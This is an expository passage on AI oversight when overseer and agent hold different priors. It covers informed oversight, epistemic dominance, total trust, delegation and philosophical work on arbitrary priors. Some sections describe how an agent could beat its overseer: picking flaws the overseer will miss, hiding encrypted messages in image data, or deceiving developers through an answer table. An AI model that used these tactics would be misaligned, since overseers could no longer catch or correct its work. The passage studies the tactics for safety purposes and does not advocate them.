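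### When the overseer's probabilities are wrong

Every step of these arguments uses the overseer's probabilities, including the step that makes the bets fair. Suppose the guesser's answers are really right more often than the overseer thinks, with each question still independent of the rest. Over ten questions, the true averages and chances would be:

| How often the guesser is right | Guesser's average lead, in nats | Chance that it finishes ahead | Average likelihood ratio |
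| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −5.1 | 5.5% | 1 |
| 60% | −2.9 | 17% | 4.4 |
| 75% | 0.4 | 53% | 29 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 93% | 141 |

The guarantee about expected loss holds under moderate errors, with the overseer still doing better on average until the guesser is right about 73% of the time. The limit on luck is more fragile, because its proof fails once the guesser is right more than half the time. If the guesser is right 90% of the time, the overseer assigns a 5.5% probability to an event that happens 93% of the time.

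In *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game*, Williams (2026) measured how quickly the ratio grows when the overseer's forecasts are poor. The data were recordings of neurons in a mouse's brain that respond to the direction of its head. One model used that direction to predict how often each neuron would fire, while a baseline, in the overseer's role, assumed a constant rate. On new data, the model took an average of about 120 milliseconds to reach 20 to 1 against the baseline for a strongly responsive neuron, and about 11 seconds for a moderately responsive one. For the least responsive neuron, the ratio drifted downwards and never reached 20. If the baseline's probabilities had been correct, the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 would have been at most 5% for each neuron.

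An overseer that falls behind by 20 to 1 has therefore either been unlucky or had the wrong probabilities, and it cannot use Ville's inequality to determine which. Its expected advantage doesn't settle the matter either, because the guesser can prove the same theorem about itself. Under the guesser's probabilities, the overseer's expected loss over the ten questions is 3.7 nats higher than the guesser's.

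Philosophers call an agent immodest if it expects its own beliefs to be more accurate than any specific alternative. Skipper's *Can Arbitrary Beliefs Be Rational?* quotes David Lewis's argument for immodesty: if you trusted a method that ranked another above itself, you should switch to the other one. On this reading, the theorem about expected loss gives the overseer no reason to adopt the guesser's forecasts, but it doesn't show that anyone else should trust the overseer.

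Skipper argues that immodesty is awkward for anyone who thinks their starting point was arbitrary, and borrows an example from Roger White. Half the pills in a jar cause a true belief and half cause a false one. Someone takes ten at random and trusts all ten resulting beliefs. To be consistent, they must conclude that all ten were truth pills, though the chance of that was 1 in 1,024. An overseer may face a similar problem if it accepts that many priors were equally reasonable, yet expects its own to be more accurate than any of the others.

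Skipper considers three responses: giving up immodesty, accepting that it is sometimes rational to credit oneself with such luck, or denying that arbitrary beliefs can be rational. Skipper leans towards the last but does not claim to have shown that it is right. An overseer that took this view would need a reason for its prior that did not come from the prior itself, and neither the expected gap nor Ville's inequality provides one. Regret bounds don't depend on trusting the overseer's probabilities, but they only limit how far it can fall behind.

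## When should an overseer's beliefs be trusted over the agent's?

An overseer and a guesser can each prove that they should expect to outperform the other, so anyone choosing between them needs another reason. Christiano modeled a simple version of this problem in a 2016 post, *Adequate oversight*, using two perfect Bayesians who may start from different priors but see every consequence of their beliefs. The agent wants the overseer to rate its proposals highly, so it has to predict what the overseer will think.

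### The hybrid prior

Suppose that in January the agent can propose the $60,000 stockpile, and that the overseer will rate the proposal in March, after reading a river gauge. Both are sure that the factory will stay open if the water is low, but they disagree about everything else:

| | Chance of high water | Chance of a shutdown if the water is high | Overall chance of a shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
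| Overseer | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Agent | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Hybrid | 80% | 20% | 16% |

If the gauge shows high water, the overseer will value the stockpile at 0.2 × $500,000 − $60,000, or $40,000. If it shows low water, the value will be −$60,000. The agent expects high water with 80% probability, so it expects an average rating of $20,000 and makes the proposal. It acts as if the chance of a shutdown were 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Christiano calls this mixture a hybrid prior, because it combines the agent's probabilities for what the overseer will see with the overseer's probabilities for what follows from it.

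The hybrid lets the overseer benefit from what the agent knows about the river. It ignores the agent's certainty that high water shuts factories, which the overseer thinks is silly. If the agent is right about the factories too, it will hold back some good proposals. For example, if the overseer had put the chance of a shutdown after high water at 10%, the hybrid figure would have been 8%. The stockpile is worth buying only above 12%, so the agent would have proposed nothing.

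This result fails once the agent can search for arguments that the overseer has not found. A perfect Bayesian's rating depends only on the evidence, because it has already weighed every argument, but a real overseer's rating also depends on which arguments it has had time to consider. Suppose a contract looks worth $100,000 to the overseer, but the agent has spent a week on it and found a clause that makes it worthless. To predict the rating, the agent has to predict the overseer's mistake, and it gets its best ratings from contracts whose faults the overseer will miss.

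### Work that is hard to check

Even an overseer who is cleverer than the agent may not know what the agent knows. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine an AI system that writes novels for a human judge. The system may be much less intelligent than the judge, but it could copy an obscure book and change the wording enough to defeat a text search. The judge would recognise the copy at once if shown both books, but may never find the original.

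Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a condition under which oversight works. The overseer's estimate of a proposal's value must be efficient relative to the agent, meaning roughly that the agent cannot foresee which way the estimate will be wrong. The agent then maximizes its expected reward by making the best proposal it can. But the condition is hard to meet even for an overseer more intelligent than the agent, because the agent, while choosing a proposal, may think of things the overseer does not.

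Suppose the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions but submits only a few of the digits. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but will probably find a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's digits belong to a correct one. A commenter points out that this agent could show its full solution, and that a reward could encourage this.

Other cases have no such remedy. Both sources describe a system that draws pictures of cats and could hide an encrypted message in the least significant digits of the image data. An overseer without the key can't distinguish the message from random digits. The recipient could prove that a picture contains a message, but no short proof can show that it doesn't. The overseer therefore needs arguments against a proposal, which the agent knows but has no reason to offer.

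The overseer could watch the agent's reasoning as well as its output. It would then have all the agent's information, but it would also need to understand how the agent thinks. Arbital would prefer a solution that assumes less.

### Epistemic dominance

By 2019, Christiano was asking for an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, which is a stronger requirement than being more intelligent. His definition of epistemic dominance in *Towards formalizing universality* involves three sets of beliefs. E₁ stands for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the agent's, and E for those of a third standpoint, from which someone judges the other two. (The choice of standpoint causes problems of its own.) The overseer dominates the agent if:

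E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

*X* can be any quantity that stays within fixed limits, and Φ is information about what the overseer and the agent believe. For any Φ, the standpoint's expected value for *X* equals its expected value for the overseer's estimate of *X*. If Φ is that the overseer's estimate is about 2 and the agent's is about 90, the standpoint's expected value for *X* is about 2.

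Christiano requires Φ to be "nice", by which he means something like simple to define and open in a technical sense. "Open" means roughly that someone could confirm the information by looking up a limited number of beliefs to a limited precision. He isn't sure this is exactly the right condition.

Suppose an overseer gives each of 100 suppliers a 2% chance of shutting, while the agent gives five of them a 90% chance and the rest 1%. From a standpoint that treats the agent's five picks as random, each of the five still has a 2% chance of shutting, so the overseer meets the definition on this question. The definition allows for the agent's lucky guesses: about one supplier in 1,000 will be picked by the agent and then shut.

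But suppose the standpoint believes that 10% of the suppliers the agent picks will shut. The agent's 90% is still far too high, but the overseer no longer dominates the agent, because it has not used the information in the agent's choice of names. To dominate the agent, the overseer would have to say 10% for those five suppliers and about 1.6% for the others. An overseer can therefore forecast much better than the agent and still fail to dominate it.

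Dominance also depends on how a computation reaches its answers. Suppose that from our standpoint we can't work out the trillionth digit of π, so we give each possibility a 10% chance. One program calculates the digit by a well-tested method, and another only prints 7. If we learn that the first program prints 7, we become almost certain that the digit is 7, but learning that the second prints 7 leaves us at 10%. An observer who already knew the digit would have no reason to prefer either program's answer, so the distinction matters only to someone who hasn't done the calculation, and the perfect Bayesians of the 2016 model are never in that position.

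### What a computation believes

Christiano would find out what the overseer believes by asking it. Asking won't work for an agent that answers dishonestly, or for a computation that doesn't answer questions. He therefore wants the overseer to dominate every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to the computation.

There are several ways to ascribe beliefs. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may suggest that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is a gain of one move). If we assume instead that it is trying to play like a person, the same moves suggest beliefs about people. A program that prints 1 for some number, but would have printed 0 if the number were composite, in some sense knows that the number is prime.

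Christiano has no exact definition of "reasonable". The main requirement is that the method of ascribing beliefs does not itself produce the knowledge it ascribes. Otherwise someone could interpret a pocket calculator's display with a code book that contains next year's flood records, and conclude that the calculator can predict floods.

A commenter objected that it is impossible in general to deduce an agent's beliefs from its outputs, because the interpretation determines what the agent believes. Another asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano replied to the second that he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes. Arbitrary interpretations don't undermine his definition, since made-up beliefs are easy to dominate. A computation is hard to dominate only when the work it does makes its beliefs accurate.

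No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations are far more sophisticated than it is. So Christiano considers a family of overseers, with more powerful ones for more complex computations. He calls the family "ascription universal" if each overseer dominates the computations matched to it. He hopes that an overseer only needs to be slightly more powerful than the computation, just as a universal computer can run any other computer's programs with only a modest loss of speed.

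A post written in response, *nuances with ascription universality*, describes a way to get round the definition. An AI system that is deceiving its developers could be replaced with a table of its answers to every possible question. The table does no thinking, so someone who looked for hidden beliefs inside it would find none, but it would mislead people exactly as the original did.

Training can produce an AI system that resembles a giant table. If a powerful system trains a simpler one to imitate it, the simpler one may give harmful answers without doing the reasoning that led to them. Christiano replied that such a table is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should have to dominate the process that produced it. According to the post, the definition can cover this, but that makes a practical guarantee harder to obtain. Even developers who could see everything inside a trained network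 might still need to understand its training.

### Learning to trust what nobody understands

Under dominance, an overseer can ignore the program that prints 7, but not a program with a record of success that nobody can explain, such as the image-labelling program in Christiano's example. The overseer must also account for that program's intermediate conclusions. For example, the program might detect a curve typical of pictures labelled "dog". An overseer that knew the label but not the curve would lack information about the picture that the program has.

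How hard this is depends on how the program works. Suppose it predicts whether Bob is bluffing at poker by reasoning from a few assumptions, such as that his eyes twitch more when he lies. The overseer can follow the reasoning and check the assumptions against past hands. Say the overseer starts by giving the assumptions a 1% chance of being true. If what happened in each of ten hands was 80% likely under the assumptions and 50% likely under the overseer's old view, that chance rises to 53%. Once the overseer believes the assumptions, it can draw the same conclusions as the program.

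A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to learn from. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains much information about them, but only as the positions of atoms. The overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with facts about people. Christiano hopes that finding one would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

His hardest example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for a fact that may or may not hold. The number where a row and a column meet should be the probability that both facts hold, but nothing in the program identifies the facts. The program chooses the table with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, among those that obey certain rules of probability. It then takes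 its forecast from the top left corner.

Suppose there are only two facts. One is that the market will rise, which has an unknown probability *a*, and the other is certainly true. The top row of the table is then *a*, *a*, and the bottom row is *a*, 1. Its determinant is *a* × 1 − *a* × *a*, which is largest when *a* is ½, so with no other information the program forecasts 50%.

A real table would have many more rows. The overseer could see that the forecasts were good without knowing what the other entries meant or whether to believe them. Christiano sketches how a Bayesian might find out:

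1. It notices that the program forecasts well. But a full statement of this claim has to describe the whole program, so its prior probability is low, and the Bayesian looks for a more probable explanation.
2. It tries different ways of matching the rows to facts about the world. A good match explains why the program imposes its rules, because they express relationships that the Bayesian already knows to hold between those facts.
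3. It compares two explanations of the program's success. One makes two separate claims: that the rules fit the facts, and that choosing the largest determinant happens to give good forecasts. The other makes a single claim, that the real world tends to be in situations that tables with large determinants describe.
4. If the single claim is simpler, the Bayesian favours it. That claim concerns the whole table, so the Bayesian comes to trust the other entries as well.

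Under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, saving ten bits makes the simpler explanation about 1,000 times as probable at the start. Christiano hopes the Bayesian would come to trust the table in exactly the cases where a person would on reflection. He calls the discussion speculative and says he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to this setting.

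A record of success also cannot distinguish "this method is right" from "this method is right whenever someone can check", because both hypotheses give the same probability to every checked answer. If the overseer starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the first, the odds will still be 20 to 1 after a million successful checks. The overseer can separate the two only by relying on its prior or examining how the method works.

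Some computations deserve trust for reasons other than their track record. If someone builds an automated mathematician that accepts only proofs approved by a proof checker, we expect its theorems to be true before it has proved any. A trusted process may also design a new method with good reasons to expect it to work. Christiano thinks an overseer could handle this case by first acquiring the process's knowledge, including the reasons to expect the method to work. He worries much more about opaque methods that simply work.

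Christiano suggests several overseers that might be universal. One is a debate between two AIs with a human judge, which lasts longer when the computation is more complex. Another is HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. He doesn't prove that either is universal. He doubts that any of his idealised versions would be universal if people had to deal with arbitrarily complicated inputs, which might lead them to behave badly. He thinks the practical versions, in which the overseer can examine a neural network and its training data, would need additional mechanisms.

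### Total trust

Philosophers have proved more about the narrower question of when to defer to an expert whose probabilities you can learn. The traditional answer, called Reflection, is that you should adopt those probabilities once you learn them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose the best-informed person in a room thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else is better informed. If you learn both who the best-informed person is and what they think, you should not adopt that 30%.

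A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert. But this allows you to defer to someone who is always wrong. Suppose you give two possibilities a 50% chance each, and the expert always gives the true one 20%. After learning that they are the expert, they could work out the truth from their own mistake, so they satisfy the rule. But if they bet before learning that they were the expert, they would lose every time.

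Dorst and colleagues propose total trust instead. You totally trust an expert if, for every quantity and every number *t*, learning that the expert expects the quantity to be at least *t* leads you to expect at least *t* yourself. They prove this is equivalent to a condition they call Value, under which, in every decision problem, you expect the expert's choice to be at least as good for you as any option you could pick yourself. The expert chooses by your values here, so you are trusting only the expert's beliefs.

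The agent that says 90% for suppliers with a 10% chance of shutting illustrates one half of the proof. The overseer doesn't totally trust this agent, because learning that the agent's probability is at least 90% raises the overseer's own only to 10%. Given a choice between $80 and a ticket that pays $100 if the supplier shuts, the agent takes the ticket, which it values at $90 but the overseer values at only $10. Whenever total trust fails, one can construct a similar choice by offering a fixed sum just below *t*. The other half of the proof, that total trust is enough for every decision, is longer.

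Trusting the expert's probability for each separate claim is not enough. In a counterexample from Dorst and colleagues, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states holds. You give the states probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert's probabilities differ from state to state but always give the bet a positive expected value (6.9, 0.3 or 0.6), so the expert will always take a bet that you want to refuse. Yet you trust this expert about every claim, even on the assumption that some other claim is true. Total trust rules this case out because it also applies to the value of the bet.

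Total trust compares you with one expert, so it doesn't settle whom to believe when two experts disagree. If two forecasters share your prior and each has seen a weather report the other hasn't, you can totally trust both, even when one says 30% and the other 70%. Christiano's definition deals with this by using a standpoint that includes information about both sets of beliefs. An overseer that dominated the second forecaster would already have taken the second report into account.

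### Handing decisions to an AI

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the concept of total trust to an AI agent that could make decisions for a person. The person is the overseer, and the agent initially has the same values.

In their simplest example, the overseer gives two states, A and B, a 50% chance each. The agent's beliefs depend on which is actual. In state A it gives A 80%, and in state B it gives B 90%. One bet pays 1 in state A and −1 in state B, and a second bet pays the opposite. The overseer expects 0 from either. The agent's expectations are:

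| | First bet | Second bet | Agent's choice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | First | 1 |
| State B | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Second | 1 |

The agent wins in both states, so the overseer expects 1 from delegating.

The overseer would also do well to delegate any other decision about these states, because it totally trusts the agent. Take any quantity that is higher in state A. If the agent's expectation reaches *t* only in state A, the overseer can infer from its doing so that the state is A. The quantity is then at least *t*, because its value in state A is higher than any average of its two values. If the agent's expectation reaches *t* in both states, the overseer learns nothing, but its own expectation is already above *t*, because it gives state A a weight of 50% and the agent in state B gives it only 10%. The same argument works for quantities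 that are higher in state B.

The agent does not satisfy Christiano's equation, however, even if we ignore any rival. On learning that the agent gives A 80%, the overseer becomes certain of A, while the equation would require it to settle on 80%. Total trust allows an expert to be too cautious in this way. (In this example, the quantity in question also determines what the agent believes, and Christiano says that his condition becomes tricky in such cases.)

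If the agent's values may differ from the overseer's, delegating every decision requires much more. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the agent must share every strict preference between actions that the overseer would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values. The theorem assumes that both maximise expected value, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is rich enough. Real AI systems may be less consistent, but the authors argue that this would only make delegation harder.

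Delegating a particular kind of decision requires less. Suppose the overseer thinks the chance of rain is 50% and knows that the agent will say 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it isn't. The only decision is whether to buy, at a given price, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The overseer never expects to do worse by letting the agent choose. At 50 cents, the agent buys only when it will rain. At 30 cents it always buys and at 90 cents it never does, just as the overseer would alone. But if the overseer learned that the agent had said 60%, it would know that rain was coming and would pay 90 cents, while the agent would still refuse.

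Even an agent that exaggerates can be useful for some decisions. The agent that forecasts a 90% chance of a shutdown for five suppliers in 100, when only 10% of those suppliers shut, would buy a stockpile for each of the five. Each stockpile saves an average of $50,000. If stockpiles cost $40,000, the overseer gains $50,000 in total by delegating, because at its own forecast of 2% it would have bought none. If they cost $60,000, the overseer loses $50,000. An overseer that knew the 10% figure could do better by deciding itself, but delegation can help when it can't see the agent's forecasts first.

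An agent can also be worth using because it has better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes and Bob can open five. If each is equally likely to face any box within reach, and opens it only when it is worth opening, Alice expects 0.67 on average and Bob expects 1.9. Alice should therefore be willing to pay Bob up to about 1.23 to take her place, even though the fee makes their interests differ. Greater reach can also do harm, because some of the extra options may be much worse.

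The paper proposes a score for comparing delegation with acting alone when the two involve different problems. The score adds the losses from bad gambles accepted to the gains from good gambles missed, then subtracts the gains from good gambles accepted, so lower is better. But a gain that the agent captures lowers the score twice, because it is left out of the missed gains and also subtracted. Delegation can therefore get the better score even when it loses money.

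In one of the paper's own examples, Alice should not delegate to Bob, although Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each with the same probability. Alice would leave it shut because the average is −$12.50. Bob learns one value that is not in the box, judges gains and losses by their square roots, and charges $50. He opens the box in six of the 12 equally likely combinations of what it holds and what he learns, for a total payoff of $275. That averages about $23 across all 12 combinations, less than half his fee, so comparing expected payoffs directly favors leaving the box shut.

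An overseer that faces many small decisions can also learn by trying both options. Herrmann and colleagues tested this in preliminary simulations, in which a standard learning algorithm repeatedly chose whether to delegate and moved towards the better policy. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

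## Whose expectation should the guarantee use?

A guarantee about expected results depends on someone's probabilities, so people with different probabilities can disagree about whether it holds. Suppose the engineers who build an overseer for the manufacturer put the chance of a shutdown at 2%, as the overseer does, while the manufacturer's manager puts it at 20%. Rejecting the $60,000 stockpile saves an average of $50,000 by the engineers' estimate but costs an average of $40,000 by the manager's.

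Christiano accepts this kind of disagreement in *Towards formalizing universality*. In his example, Google engineers believe that their AI serves the user's interests reasonably well, but the user has different beliefs and may not agree. He thinks this need not be a big problem, since the same can happen with any product, however good the engineers' intentions. The AI could also defer to the user's beliefs where they differ from the engineers'. But someone still has to judge whether it defers properly, and Christiano grants that such evaluations must eventually rest on somebody's beliefs.

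### What the judge has to know

By his definition, an overseer dominates an agent if someone judging from a third standpoint would trust the overseer's estimates whatever they learned about the agent's. This standard is hard for an overseer to meet. A debate judged by Paul may meet it from Paul's standpoint, but a debate judged by Alice can't meet it from his standpoint unless he believes that she knows everything he knows.

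To see why, take any fact that Paul is sure of, and let *X* be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Paul expects *X* to be 1, so the definition requires him to expect Alice's estimate of *X* to be 1. Her estimate can't be higher than 1, so he must be sure that it is exactly 1. The fact can be trivial. One commenter asked about a random number that Paul has just thought up, which Alice can't know.

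The commenter suggested a weaker condition, which requires only that once Paul has heard Alice's estimate, nothing else about her beliefs or the agent's should change his mind. A reply showed that this doesn't help. Suppose Paul knows that a truck is going to the east warehouse, and Alice knows that the east warehouse holds 100 pumps and the west one none. Neither knows what the other knows. If Paul asks how many pumps there are where the truck is going, Alice says 50. If he then learns how many she thinks are in the east warehouse, he changes his answer to 100. Her first estimate left this out because she didn't know where the truck was going.

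### The chemistry argument

One could avoid these demands by judging the overseer from a less informed standpoint. Christiano had a practical reason to consider this, because he feared that people might behave badly when given arbitrarily complicated inputs and so wanted to show them only simple ones. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they work with a lot of material at once. A chemist, for example, might spot the flaw in a plan only after reading all hundred pages. Limiting the inputs removes that knowledge, so the overseer fails the test from our own standpoint. It might pass from a standpoint that lacks the same knowledge, but Christiano saw that one would then have to explain why that standpoint is good enough.

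Dai thought it obviously wasn't. If the agent's trick looks likely to fail from a less informed standpoint, either it will fail or that standpoint is too weak to predict its success. Dai argued that one should by default trust such a standpoint less than one's own, and that Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise.

Christiano replied with an example in which someone convinces you that you would expect an AI to produce good outcomes if you didn't know much chemistry. He thought you should be pretty happy with this. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have seen coming, but overall you should expect not to have a safety problem.

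His argument works for plans that nobody has examined. Suppose one plan in 100 has a chemical flaw that would cause a disaster. Someone who knows this rate but knows no chemistry would give each plan a 1% chance of disaster. A chemist who read all 100 plans would say nearly 0% for 99 of them and nearly 100% for the other, which also averages about 1%. So a chemist who hasn't read a particular plan can share the other person's confidence in it. But Dai's default is correct when the chemist has read the plan and found the flaw, because the chemist then has no reason to be reassured by what someone without their training would expect.

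The person who knows no chemistry must also know roughly how much they don't know. Someone who has never heard that mixing cleaning products can release poisonous gas might put the risk at one in a million instead of 1%. They also need to know how the agent chooses its plans. If each plan has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the agent drafts 100 and submits the cheapest, it will submit a flawed plan 63% of the time when flawed plans are cheaper because they leave out safety equipment. A person can work this out without knowing any chemistry, but only if they know that flawed plans tend to look cheaper. It is therefore more dangerous not to know how chemistry could matter than not to know the chemistry itself. This is a problem for Christiano's restricted overseer, because it is hard to list everything that people can no longer work out when they see only simple inputs.

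Christiano was not satisfied with the argument. Having to reason about what you would expect if you knew less chemistry seemed to him a sign that the definition was deficient. He saw some appeal in less informed standpoints, because a formal proof that an AI is safe could hardly include everything we know. But he expected to change the definition before anyone had to rely on such a proof.

Christiano hoped that a better definition would use justified belief and not depend on a standpoint. The overseer might then have to know whatever the agent was justified in believing. Even someone who knows that the right code is 4071 would consider an agent unjustified if it staked its plan on that code without evidence. But Christiano had no immediate idea of how to define justification, and he noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.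 The definition would have to settle which priors are justified, which is where an overseer and a guesser with the same evidence disagree.

### Disagreeing with nothing left to share

In 1976, Robert Aumann published a proof that Bayesians with the same prior cannot disagree if their opinions are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. This holds even if each person has different information, because an opinion is a powerful summary of what its holder knows (Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib, 2015). If the overseer's forecast of 2% and the guesser's forecast of 90% are common knowledge, and neither has made a mistake, the two must have started from different priors.

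In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) gives another way to check whether two agents could have started from the same prior. He proves that they could have reached their possible later opinions by learning from a shared prior only if, for each agent, that prior is a weighted average of the opinions the agent might have reached. Suppose the overseer could have ended up at 2% or 10%, depending on what it learned, and the guesser at 40% or 90%. The overseer's prior must then lie between 2% and 10% and the guesser's between 40% and 90%, so they can't have shared one. If the overseer could instead have ended up at 2% or 60%, both could have started at 50%. The check requires knowing the opinions each agent might have formed, as well as the ones it did form.

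### Lucky to have the right standards

Suppose the overseer and the guesser learn that a developer tossed a coin to decide which of them got which prior. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) asks whether such news should make someone less confident. In one example, a scholar tosses a coin to choose between Harvard and Oxford. He goes to Oxford and comes to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true because of what their words mean from those that depend on facts about the world. He then learns that he would have rejected the distinction at Harvard on the same relevant evidence.

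Elga's answer depends on how the university influenced the scholar. If both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at each are too easily impressed by the local experts, then the scholar has probably broken his own standards and should be less confident. He is like a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair judgement without warning. She should doubt her calculation even if it is flawless.

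The universities may instead teach different standards, which their students apply perfectly. In that case, Elga argues, the coin toss gives the scholar no special reason for doubt. By the same test, if the developer's coin toss gave the guesser faulty arithmetic that exaggerates its forecasts, the guesser should become less confident. But if the toss gave it a different prior, which it applies correctly, it may keep its forecast of 90% and the overseer may keep its forecast of 2%.

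One could object that at most one of the two priors is justified, so each agent had at least a 50% chance of getting an unjustified one, and neither has any independent reason to think it was the lucky one. Elga admits that this argument has force. But it depends on the step from "I have no independent reason to believe this" to "it would be unreasonable to be confident of this", and the same step would cast doubt on any coherent set of beliefs, whether or not a coin was involved. Elga doesn't say how to resist that general scepticism, but he claims that whatever answers it will also answer the argument about the coin.

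A harder case for Elga is a person who learns that a coin toss last night determined whether their brain would be put in a vat and fed false experiences. It would be feeble to reply, "How lucky that I'm not in the vat!" Elga says this case is different because people can step back from what they see and correct for it, as they do when they put on tinted glasses. They can't step back in the same way from their judgement of everything they know, including the news about the coin.

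Elga supports this with the example of Jill, whose parents tossed a coin when she was a baby to decide whether to give her a drug that would make arguments for God seem more persuasive. They show her the drug, a video of the toss and an old newspaper report. Whatever opinion about God she ends up with, the coin will have shaped it. So if nobody could reasonably stand by a judgement they knew a coin had shaped, Jill could never reasonably accept what her parents have shown her. Elga considers this absurd, and concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to say "I got lucky".

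This allows both the overseer and the guesser to keep their priors. Each may reasonably consider itself lucky, but that doesn't help a manager who has to choose between their forecasts.

### Skipper's three claims

In Skipper's example, a person who credits themselves with picking ten truth pills in a row also says "I got lucky", and in that case the belief seems plainly irrational. Skipper therefore thinks we must give up one of three claims: that arbitrary beliefs can be rational, that rational people expect their own beliefs to be the most accurate, or that it is never rational to credit oneself with such luck.

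A belief is arbitrary in Skipper's sense if it was influenced by something the believer considers irrelevant to the truth. Luck in having evidence doesn't make a belief arbitrary. For example, people today know that the earth circles the sun only because they were born recently enough to have the evidence. So a guesser that came across the river authority's report by accident doesn't hold an arbitrary belief, but one that got its prior from a coin toss does.

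Suppose the overseer also got its prior from the toss and considers that prior rational. Based on its 2%, it expects the guesser's squared error to be 0.77 higher than its own. It therefore has to believe the toss gave it the more accurate prior, although it has no independent reason to think so. The guesser expects the overseer's error to be higher by the same amount, based on its 90%, so it has to believe that it got lucky.

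Elga would give up the third claim. Skipper objects that Elga's reasons for doing so come from accepting the other two, so they won't persuade anyone who hasn't yet decided which claim to reject. Skipper also reports Joshua Schechter's objection that one's most basic standards seem immune to criticism if it is never rational to doubt them. This matters for oversight because a bold guesser with a bad prior could use Elga's argument to dismiss every complaint about how it got that prior.

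Another possible solution is to stop using exact probabilities. Miriam Schoenfield suggests that when people realise that something irrelevant influenced a belief, they tend to retreat to a range, such as 20% to 30%. Under certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, someone who holds such a range doesn't expect it to be more accurate than every exact probability. They can therefore move to an exact figure without expecting to lose accuracy. But Skipper points out that the problem returns as soon as someone picks a figure. If an overseer with a range of 2% to 90% settles on exactly 2%, it will immediately expect 2% to be more accurate than 90%, although it had no reason to prefer 2% a moment earlier.

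### Where the priors came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that agents who agree enough about how they got their priors must have the same prior. He imagines each agent also has a "pre-prior", the beliefs it would have had before learning which priors it and others would get. His pre-rationality condition requires an agent's prior to equal its pre-prior updated on who got which prior.

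The argument is short. In the example of the developer's coin, the overseer's pre-prior has to satisfy both of these conditions:

- If the overseer gets the 2% prior and the guesser gets the 90% prior, the chance of a shutdown is 2%.
- If they get each other's priors, the chance of a shutdown is 90%.

If the overseer accepts that the toss had nothing to do with the factory, the chance of a shutdown must be the same in both cases. But 2% and 90% are different, so the overseer can't be pre-rational.

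Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. To be pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior is related to the size of the universe only through its relation to their own prior. Genes can't justify such beliefs. If there were a gene for optimism, chance would decide which siblings inherited it, so those who did would not have more reason to be optimistic.

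The forum post *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose "optimism" setting was chosen by a drunk programmer. At −100, the AI expects disaster everywhere. A guesser with this setting might predict that every factory will shut. Hanson's condition rules out these forecasts unless the guesser can explain why the programmer would have chosen a higher setting in a safer world.

The condition can allow different priors if something connects them to the facts. Suppose the manager gives even odds that wet years shut riverside factories. Training on supplier records produces a prior like the guesser's 80% of the time if they do and 10% of the time if they don't. On learning that training produced the guesser's prior, the manager should raise the probability that wet years shut the factories from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If a coin toss produced the prior, the probability should stay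 at 50%. This is the most useful part of Hanson's argument for someone choosing between the two agents. Elga and Skipper ask what an agent may believe about itself, but the manager can investigate how a developer made each agent.

Dai objected to pre-rationality with the example of an AI whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether the AI will give a later coin toss a 60% or a 40% chance of landing heads. The AI can know its belief was chosen this way and still obey every law of probability, and Hanson doesn't say how it could become pre-rational. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, another forum post, agrees that this is a gap, but also agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the AI's position. It adds that a real agent has no pre-prior, so it is unclear why a rule about pre-priors should persuade one. In the comments, Hanson replied that finding a way to become fully rational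 from any starting point was too hard to do all at once, and that he was only adding one possible constraint.

The post takes Hanson to mean that people who learn that genes made them unusually optimistic or pessimistic should move towards the average for their species. One commenter saw no reason to think this average would be more accurate. If the overseer and the guesser did the same, they would average 2% and 90% to get 46%, and buy the stockpile. But if the developer had tossed a coin between priors of 2% and 4%, the average would be 3% and they would reject the stockpile. The factory is the same in both cases, so the decision would still be arbitrary, but it would depend on whoever picked the two priors instead of on the coin.

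### A guarantee under every prior

If nobody can say which prior is right, the overseer could use a set of priors and approve an action only if its expected value is higher than that of doing nothing under every prior in the set. The engineers and the manager could then each rely on the guarantee, because their own probabilities would be in the set.

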